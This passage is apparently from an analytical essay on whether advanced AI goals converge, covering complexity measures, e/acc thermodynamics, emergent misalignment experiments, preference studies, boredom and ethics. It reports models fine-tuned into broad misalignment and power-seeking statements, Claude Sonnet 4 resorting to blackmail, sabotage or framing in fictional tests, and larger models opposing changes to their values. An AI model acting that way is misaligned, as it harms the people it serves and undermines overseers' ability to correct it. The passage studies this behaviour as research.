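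They measure this with *apparent complexity*, the information left after blurring away fine detail. In their simulation, it stayed small when the particles moved independently, but rose to a peak and fell again when they interacted. Someone has to choose how much to blur, and the choice may reflect human eyesight. Aaronson and colleagues reply that large features are easier for any observer to detect. This is a reasonable defense for measuring coffee, but it is weaker when an AI is trying for a high score, because the AI could make static with grains too large for the blur to remove.

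Other measures also have unexpected winners. The physicist Charles Bennett compares several of them in *Complexity in the Universe*.

| Measure | What it counts | Something that would score very highly |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Bits in the shortest program for the object | Random noise |
| Apparent complexity | Bits left after blurring | Coarse-grained noise |
| Remote mutual information | Bits that distant parts have in common | Copies of one long random string |
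| Sophistication | Bits needed for the object's regularities, without its random details | Strings known only from an abstract proof |
| Logical depth | Computing steps needed to produce the object from a short description | The saved result of an enormous calculation |

The *sophistication* of a string is the length of the first part of its shortest two-part description. The first part describes a set of strings with the same regularities, and the second picks out the particular string from that set. For coin flips, the set is "all strings of this length", which takes very few bits to describe, so noise has almost no sophistication. Aaronson and colleagues show that a process with a simple initial state and simple random rules will almost never produce a highly sophisticated string. If the universe is such a process, even rainforests almost certainly have low sophistication.

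Bennett prefers *logical depth*. An object is deep if nearly all the ways a computer might produce it take a long time. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. Broken glass isn't deep, even though its fragments fit together intricately, because a hammer can make it in an instant. Depth can't grow quickly, which matches how life developed. In the 1990s, Nick Szabo asked in *Measuring Complexity* whether complexity is valuable, and thought depth "comes closer to measuring value" than counting bits does. A condor's DNA and a hot gas may both take a great many bits to describe, but only the DNA is deep.

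Szabo may be right that much of what people value is deep, but it doesn't follow that they value depth itself. An AI that wanted only depth could get it without people, by running one computation for as long as its energy lasted and storing the answer. It might keep a record of life on Earth, since evolution has already done the computation that makes life deep, but it probably wouldn't keep the organisms themselves. Bennett observes that a bottle full of bacteria is only slightly more complex than the single bacterium that can quickly fill it.

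Physics does not push toward complexity in the long run. Aaronson and colleagues describe the universe as following the same course as cream mixing into coffee, from a smooth beginning through galaxies and planets to an almost featureless end in about 10¹⁰⁰ years. An AI that learned this would know that complexity is temporary. That might interest an agent that already cared about complexity, but it would not matter to a paperclip maker.

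### The will of the universe

The effective accelerationists, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, claim that physics supports their aims. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written under the name Beff Jezos, starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of *dissipative adaptation*. In the Notes' version, the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (in the physical sense of energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. The Notes treat life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy. These civilisations needn't contain people, since the movement has "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

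*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but not this use of it. England considers a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from an outside source, such as sunlight, and compares the probabilities of two later states. Their relative probability depends on how much energy the system dissipates on the way to each state, but also on how close each state is to equilibrium, how easily the change could reverse, and how much the dissipation varies between paths. The Notes rely only on the amount of energy dissipated.

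Even dissipation doesn't clearly favour life. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury has no life, yet it absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth. The universe as a whole doesn't meet England's conditions, since it has no known outside source of energy. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic account, also predicts that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

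Even if the physics were right, it would leave the matter open if people can slow the process down, and accelerationists would need some other reason to speed it up. The critique remarks that someone thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't get to choose whether to obey gravity, but the Notes urge people to speed the process up and complain about those who would slow it down. A reader commenting on the Notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back.

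An AI that made maximising entropy its goal would have no use for a civilisation. It should throw everything it can reach, including its own factories, into the nearest black hole. Dropping a kilogram of matter into a black hole ten times as heavy as the Sun adds about 10⁴⁸ units of entropy, measured in multiples of Boltzmann's constant. If a civilisation could turn the same kilogram entirely into heat and radiate it into the cold of space, that would add only about 2 × 10³⁹, some 400 million times less. The critique makes a similar comparison with bacteria and reaches the same conclusion.

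The accelerationists could fairly answer that they don't want entropy for its own sake, since the Notes describe turning free energy into "utility" at ever grander scales. But thermodynamics doesn't define utility, and a paperclip maximiser that captured a galaxy's energy would be turning it into utility by its own measure.

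## Language models: how far trained dispositions spread or converge

Most arguments about where AI goals end up use hypothetical agents, but researchers can test existing language models. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Engineers then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it a helpful assistant. Training gives a model dispositions, such as politeness, that also affect its answers to questions it has never seen.

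The main experiments on these dispositions show whether a disposition spreads beyond the situations it was trained in, and whether models that know more also have more similar preferences. They give only indirect evidence about how refining a model's ontology affects its goal, because none of them replaces the ontology while holding the goal fixed. Fine-tuning changes what a model does but leaves most of its knowledge alone, and large models differ from small ones in their training and goals as well as their knowledge.

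### From insecure code to world domination

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code but also gave toxic answers to general questions, which Betley's group called *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the group trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The second result suggests that the apparent bad intention behind the code mattered more than the flaws.

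Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the same effect with subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. They fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples from one field at a time, and trained control models on good answers from the same field. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade each model's 240 answers. The models trained on harmful answers gave coherent but misaligned answers between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, while no control model gave more than one such answer.

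The effect is easy to weaken. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one became noticeably misaligned on other topics, in about 18 per cent of its answers.

### Why the broad habit is easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes generally misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. They compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions and found that general misalignment is much easier to reach, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Efficiency here is roughly how well a solution fits the training data for the size of the change it makes to the network, and stability is how well it survives small disturbances. They also found that the general solution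 consistently fits the narrow data better, according to a forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a narrow solution that fit the advice equally well but behaved better on other questions. They found no meaningful example. In most of their experiments, the better a model had learned its bad examples, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions. They varied the schedule for only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution might still be found with others.

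One way to understand this is to count bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the rule that minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the data once the rule has helped to encode it. Suppose the rule "give harmful advice" takes 10 bits, and "give harmful advice about medicine and good advice about everything else" takes 25. If all the training examples are medical, both rules fit them equally well, so the shorter one wins however many examples there are. Now add *n* ordinary conversations with good answers, and suppose that each costs 2 extra bits under the general rule. The narrow rule wins when

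25 < 10 + 2*n*,

which takes only eight conversations. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning could explain why chat data nearly eliminated the effect in *Activation Oracles*.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) makes a theoretical argument closer to the convergence claim. The best policy may have to recognise which environment it is in and act differently in each. A policy that pursues an instrumentally convergent aim could act much the same everywhere, so it might be simple enough for training to favour it even if it scores slightly worse. As with the agent that came to value keys, the cause would be training, not a better world model.

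### Simple goals or familiar characters

Emergently misaligned models produce outputs that resemble a villain's speech, not requests for molecular shapes. These results therefore give less support than they might seem to for Ngo's argument that a pressure toward simplicity leads to squiggles.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains this by *personas*, the types of character that a model learns to imitate from text. Training on wrong answers in one area can bring out a persona that misbehaves in many others. Vetter and colleagues tested this with a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found features that were more active in the misaligned models than in the controls, then strengthened them one at a time in well-behaved models. One of these features is normally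 active during attempts to make an assistant act "evil". Strengthening it made 62 per cent of a model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Strengthening another made a model write "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Features picked at random almost never had such effects.

They then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. They found stories about villains and domination, but also sarcastic and cynical writing on many topics. Fine-tuning on the human-written pages, recast as answers to questions, produced at most 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, with few incoherent answers. The same procedure with random pages gave 4 per cent in the same model.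 Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than create a new one.

Personas probably don't fully explain emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most unpopular answers caused broad misalignment, and so did the most popular ones, to a lesser extent. That looks more like a model losing some of its earlier safety training than adopting a villainous persona. Yet *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models that never had safety training, so losing it can't explain every case. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some features also weaken in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour.

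The concept of a villain is simple only for a network that has already read thousands of stories about villains, since a villain is not simple to describe in physical terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes the related point that a model may correct errors in human feedback if its pretraining makes the intended behaviour the simpler fit. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to reveal a pull toward categories in human text, and a network pretrained on very different text might have moved toward something else.

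Most of Vetter and colleagues' features involve the pursuit of power and control. Convergence could explain this, since power and control help with almost any goal, but the stories explain it equally well, because villains in fiction usually want power.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how close its internal representation of each of 822 prompts was to the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, so single prompts are probably less predictable. The same content caused about half as much misalignment when they presented it as code instead of advice.

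They also tested whether different training data produce misalignment along the same direction in a network's internal activity. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 per cent. If every kind of bad training led to the same attractor, removing either direction would probably reduce misaligned answers.

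Their comparison with personas is less convincing. They instructed ordinary models to be evil and found, on average, almost no correlation between distance and harmfulness. But the four models differed widely. In one, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so instruction and fine-tuning looked much the same in that model.

### Whether larger models want the same things

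Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the preferences of 23 language models as released, whereas work on emergent misalignment studies models that have been trained badly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose between two at a time. They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

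From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, with some random variation. If outcome *x* has average utility μ*ₓ* and variance σ*ₓ*², the model should choose it over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

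Larger models had more coherent preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent did. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Coherent agents can want opposite things, but Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. This is probably the most direct evidence that existing AIs' preferences converge as the AIs improve.

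The details don't fit the proposed universal goals very well. If intelligence turned power into a final goal, more capable models should value power more. But models liked non-coercive power moderately regardless of capability, and more capable models disliked coercive power more. The models also seemed to value means for the outcomes they lead to. Larger models tended to value a situation more when it was likely to lead to a good outcome, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. But GPT-4o also valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, which no theory of universal goals predicts.

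It isn't clear how stable such preferences are. A model forced to choose A or B can't answer that two lives are worth the same. Small models may also misunderstand more of the questions, which would make their preferences look less coherent and less alike, even if every model had learned the same values.

Tests of misalignment have similar weaknesses. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of Betley's eight questions. Across 200 such endings, a question's average harmfulness score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Some of this variation must be chance, since each score came from only 30 answers. But measurements of the network's internal activity predicted part of it, so the meaningless endings seem to have affected the answers. Mazeika and colleagues' questions may be less fragile, since they combined answers to several wordings.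 Still, a preference that depends on wording would be a poor candidate for a final goal.

### Good training that spreads and good training that doesn't

Training a model to behave well in one setting often doesn't affect it widely, as might be expected if dispositions naturally moved toward a few targets. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". At Anthropic, where Lindsey's team works, efforts to shape the character of the company's Claude models have often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AIs. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs made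 no substantial difference in realistic tests.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some training did carry over. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime 22 per cent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI refused to misbehave lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

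A much smaller dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, produced the same result. It contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of scenarios and did better on a separate, broader audit. The result depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. A general drift toward good behaviour wouldn't depend so heavily on this editing.

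Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came largely from pretraining. In situations that safety training hadn't covered, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran these tests itself, mostly on its small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods may work less well elsewhere.

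Lindsey's assessment and Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible. Good behaviour spread when the training text gave reasons for it or described a whole character, and much less when it only showed the right action. Bad behaviour may spread more easily from narrow examples because human text already describes the kind of character who would act that way.

### Agreement without an attractor

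Mazeika and colleagues themselves think that models' preferences probably become more alike because the models learn from overlapping data. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the shared text teaches every model the same list of utilities, *s*, and model *i* learns it with its own random errors, *e*ᵢ:

*u*ᵢ = *s* + *e*ᵢ.

If the errors are independent, the similarity between two models' lists, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, will be about

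|*s*|² / (|*s*|² + |*e*|²).

This is 0.5 when the errors are as large as what the text teaches, and it rises to 0.9 if larger models learn the text more accurately and the errors shrink to a third of that size. The models would then converge on whatever the text contained, just as networks trained on the same text may come to represent the world in similar ways.

Fine-tuning could also increase agreement between models. Companies reward their assistants for many of the same things, such as being helpful and refusing dangerous requests, and they can train one model on another's answers. Models from different companies might then agree because their training was similar, which would not be evidence about which goals are best.

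Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide some evidence for this explanation. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents describing the values a model was supposed to have. Two models could then end up with different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This shows that text can determine how a disposition generalizes, though it doesn't rule out a universal attractor that would become stronger in more capable models.

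### An experiment that could tell them apart

Researchers could test the shared-data explanation by teaching models the same facts but different values. They would need several large collections of text that agree about physics, geography and arithmetic, but whose narrators admire different things, such as hospitality in one and tidy records in another. They would then train small and large models from scratch on each collection, without shared fine-tuning, and compare the models' preferences.

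| Explanation | Large models trained on the same collection | Large models trained on different collections |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | More alike than small ones | No more alike than small ones |
| Universal attractor | More alike than small ones | More alike than small ones |

One language model shouldn't write all the collections, since its own preferences might get into every one of them.

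This still wouldn't test refinement, because each model would learn its ontology and its values together. A second experiment would have to change the ontology after the goals had been learned. Researchers could train agents in a simulated world of blocks, rewarding some for collecting red blocks, others for hollow ones and others for heavy ones. They would then stop all rewards and give the agents instruments that reveal the particles inside the blocks. The agents would be trained only to predict what the instruments show. The researchers would then let the agents build whatever they liked out of particles.

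If the agents rebind their goals, each should build something recognisably like what it used to collect. If their goals drift, they might build many unrelated things. If the convergence claim is right, agents with different starting goals would end up building the same few things. The experiment would need a control group that spent just as long learning to predict ordinary blocks, without the instruments. Further training can change a network's behaviour even when nothing is obviously wrong with the training data, as happened with the popular chemistry answers, so only a difference between the two groups would be evidence that the new ontology had changed the goals.

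## Boredom: whether a convergent goal would be humanlike

Even if most advanced AIs end up wanting much the same thing, the outcome won't necessarily be good. People might judge it by whether it keeps humans alive, whether it contains experiences or activities that humans would value, or whether it is valuable by some nonhuman standard. An outcome can do well on one of these and badly on another.

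Boredom is a good test case because it seems both useful and humanlike. An agent that never tried anything new would miss better ways to achieve its goal, so one might expect every intelligent agent to get bored. If so, even a universe run by alien machines would keep some of the variety that people enjoy.

### Exploring and then stopping

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that a convergent form of boredom would not be humanlike. Any agent has to divide its effort between exploring, which means looking for better options, and exploiting the best option it has found. A paperclip maximiser would spend a while looking for efficient methods, then use the best one over and over. Humans, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, even though boredom may have evolved because exploring helped our ancestors.

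Suppose a paperclip maximiser has ten machines and a million rounds, and can run one machine per round. One machine makes a clip 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, but the AI doesn't know which is best. It tries each machine *n* times, then sticks with whichever did best. The trials lose 0.9*n* clips on average, because 9*n* of them use a machine that makes 0.1 fewer clips per round. Choosing the wrong machine after the trials would lose nearly 100,000 clips. Trying each machine about 700 times minimises the expected loss, and leaves less than one chance in a thousand of a wrong choice. The AI therefore explores for 7,000 rounds and runs the same machine for the other 993,000. If it dropped bad machines early, it could stop exploring sooner.

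Now suppose a being that tires of repetition has ten pastimes. At full enjoyment, its favourite is worth 0.6 per round and each of the others is worth 0.5. It gets a tenth of the full enjoyment from something it did in the previous round, two tenths if it last did it two rounds ago, and so on up to full enjoyment after ten rounds. Over a million rounds, repeating its favourite would bring 0.06 per round, or about 60,000 in total, while rotating through all ten would bring an average of 0.51, or 510,000. So it keeps rotating throughout, even though it knows which pastime it likes best.

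A being that does the same ten things in the same order forever still doesn't have quite the human kind of boredom. Roughly, Yudkowsky considers something novel if it can teach you something that your earlier insights don't cover, so changing the colour of the pixels doesn't make a video game level new. People also don't get bored of some activities, including very basic ones like breathing and very general ones like thinking. Aliens might differ from us about what counts as new or what can get boring, and happily play one level forever in slightly different colours. Schmidhuber's formula for curiosity also rewards learning, but an agent can satisfy it with encrypted boxes that few people would want to watch for long.

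One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suspected that the essay described Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not the human one, because many people are content to keep winning the same way for years. Another replied that these people's lives vary more than they appear to from a distance. People clearly differ in how much novelty they want, but hardly anyone would choose to relive a single hour forever.

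### Whether the exploring would ever end

The ten machines never change, so the AI can easily finish exploring. A commenter on *Complex value systems are required to realize valuable futures* objects that this is unrealistic because a task such as expanding through the galaxy would keep raising new problems. If somebody reshuffled the machines every 100,000 rounds and told the AI each time, it should try each machine about 475 times after every reshuffle, which would take nearly 5 per cent of its time instead of 0.7 per cent. Some of Yudkowsky's readers also say that competition would eliminate minds that couldn't get bored. They point out that parrots and dogs, which have to learn a lot, seem to suffer from boredom, while sea urchins don't.

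The objection does show that the exploration could last a long time. But an AI spreading at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, and the smallest stars shine for about ten trillion. Unless rivals keep changing the problem, nearly all of the future comes after the expansion. The exploration would also serve whatever goal the AI had. A search for better paperclip machinery might involve a lot of clever engineering that nobody enjoys.

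Yudkowsky thinks there is a medium probability that an evolved alien species would have something like human boredom, and a low probability that a paperclip maximiser would. These are only guesses, but the difference makes sense because evolution often turns means into ends, while a paperclip maximiser can calculate the value of information directly.

### What one missing value would cost

Later in January 2009, Yudkowsky generalised the point by arguing that human value is fragile, in the sense that losing one part of it could remove nearly everything worthwhile. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither. A third makes real discoveries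 but isn't conscious, so nobody appreciates them. (He isn't sure that this last one is possible.)

How fragile value looks depends on who is judging. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a future full of hedonium loses nothing by being repetitive. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to end up that way, once people had dealt with suffering elsewhere. Most people would probably agree with Yudkowsky that such a future is "nearly worthless", but that judgement depends on valuing variety and real achievement, which even some humans don't.

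### Whether coherence leads to ethics

The philosopher Steve Petersen is more hopeful in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), and his argument doesn't depend on boredom. It starts with the claim that a goal like making paperclips is vague. Programmers can't settle every question in advance, such as whether staples count, so the AI will have to learn what its final goal is.

That sounds impossible because, as Häggström argued, an AI that revises its goal to meet a deeper standard must have had that standard as its goal all along. Without such a standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes that the AI fill in the details by looking for *coherence*, fitting all its beliefs and aims together as well as it can. He thinks this standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself.

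Coherence also has to extend over time, so a coherent agent doesn't plot against its future selves. Petersen borrows an example of such plotting from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street. A woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

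An AI that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp distinction between its future selves and its descendants, so Petersen expects it to treat both as continuing the same project. Looking back, it would see that it is itself continuing a project of its designers, who wanted clips that hold paper. Their goals overlap with other people's, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

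In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and not care about their conclusions. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung replies that, on this view, a machine that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone wouldn't have made a sincere moral judgement, but it would be no less dangerous. He also notes that engineers can already train systems to pursue almost any reward, including game-playing systems that go round in circles collecting points.

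This seems right about an AI that already has a definite goal. But Petersen is describing an AI that is still working out what its goal means, and arguments about how agents protect their goals don't cover that period either. The trouble with his argument is that coherence doesn't determine whose goals the AI has to include. It could toss a coin to settle the question of staples and always follow the result. Petersen himself mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. People often learn what their parents hoped they would become without feeling bound by it. Training might give an AI a reason to defer to its designers, but coherence alone wouldn't.

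Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and accepts that his argument may fail for an AI whose goal needs no interpretation, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. The argument has about six steps. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent for the chance of all six holding to be 30 per cent. That looks too high for the step from an AI's successors back to its designers.

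### Trade among equals

A different hope is that AIs living among equals would learn to cooperate, whatever they wanted. Suppose two AIs can trade in every round, and each gains 3 units of resources if both are honest. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, they get 1 each. Each AI stays honest until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Let *p* be the chance that there will be another round. Honesty pays if

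3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is at least one half. It doesn't matter whether the AIs want teacups or theorems, as long as both can use the resources. Keeping bargains may therefore be about as universal as any aim on Omohundro and Bostrom's list.

Now suppose one AI becomes strong enough to seize everything the other owns, worth 1,000 units, at no risk. Even if *p* is 99 per cent, honest trade is worth only 300, so it seizes everything. Humans would probably be in the weaker position. When white-faced capuchin monkeys need help in a fight, they prefer allies that outrank their opponents, so they are less likely to turn to a weak monkey, even a friendly one.

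Many people treat the powerless fairly. One explanation is that reciprocity, like boredom, began as a useful policy and became something people value for its own sake. An AI that cooperates only because it helps it achieve its goals need not come to value cooperation in the same way. Trade between AIs also need not involve anything people care about. For example, two machines could trade steel for clay forever, with perfect honesty, to make paperclips and teacups.

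### Which alien goals deserve sympathy

Christiano asks which AIs would be *good successors* even if they were not aligned with human wishes. An AI qualifies if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the successor's future has to be at least 90 per cent as good as an aligned AI's.

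Christiano warns against confusing this with whether an AI deserves moral concern. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* uses animals to illustrate the difference. Many people think pigs deserve moral concern because they can suffer, but they wouldn't put a pig in charge of the galaxy. Christiano adds that people like to think of AIs as our children, when they could just as well compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through space in pursuit of something like profit.

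Christiano's best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of the Earth. People would show it the real world and hand over control, but only after checking that it would do the same for others. If every decent civilisation did this when it faced extinction, they would only be exchanging worlds. Christiano admits that this is an implausible way to build an AI. The proposal also doesn't support the convergence claim, because the case for these aliens rests on their having evolved much as we did, not on their understanding of physics.

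He roughly guessed that good successors could recover a quarter of the value people would lose by failing to align AI, though he thought the figure might be zero or more than 90 per cent. He would still much prefer an aligned AI, which would leave people time to decide what they want.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later essay, suggests that many people expect unaligned AIs to be worthless because those people picture a paperclip maximiser. It finds no clear answer on whether unaligned AIs would be less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. Someone who cares only about total welfare might then be almost indifferent between the two, while someone who cares about the human species, or about people alive today, has a much clearer reason to want aligned AI. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, one participant thought a misaligned AI's future would have some value, perhaps half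 from the AI itself and half from a kind of bargain with distant civilisations.

A non-human standard needs limits, however. If any goal could serve as the standard, every outcome would pass, since a paperclip maximiser would judge a galaxy of paperclips excellent. The welfare of all conscious beings is a more useful standard. Yudkowsky would add that the wish to welcome strange minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser lacks.

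### When the standards disagree

The table applies the three standards to several possible outcomes, using the welfare of conscious beings as the one that isn't specifically human.

| Outcome | Does it keep humans alive? | Does it contain things humans would value? | Is it good for conscious beings of any kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI runs the best paperclip machine forever | No | No | Only if the AI enjoys it |
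| Hedonium fills the universe | No | Some utilitarians think so | Yes, if pleasure is all that matters |
| An AI breeds people to order paperclips | Yes | Very little | Probably not |
| A curious AI keeps a small sample of humans | Yes, a few | Its discoveries, perhaps | Doubtful |
| Unconscious machines do brilliant science | No | Yes, but nobody enjoys it | No |
| Conscious aliens have their own art and friendships | Not necessarily | Quite possibly | Yes |

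If Tegmark is right that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any physics problem, simple goals are especially unlikely to keep us alive. But an AI doesn't need humanlike tastes to spare people. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that alien motives could still be safe, though it accepts that people would find it harder to predict how they apply in new situations. For example, an AI that never felt bored might fill the rest of the galaxy with identical machines but leave Earth alone because it had a firm rule against taking what belongs to others.

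Outcomes can also be worse than an empty universe. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if that made them more efficient. Even if their work were endlessly varied and full of discoveries, they would be better off not existing.
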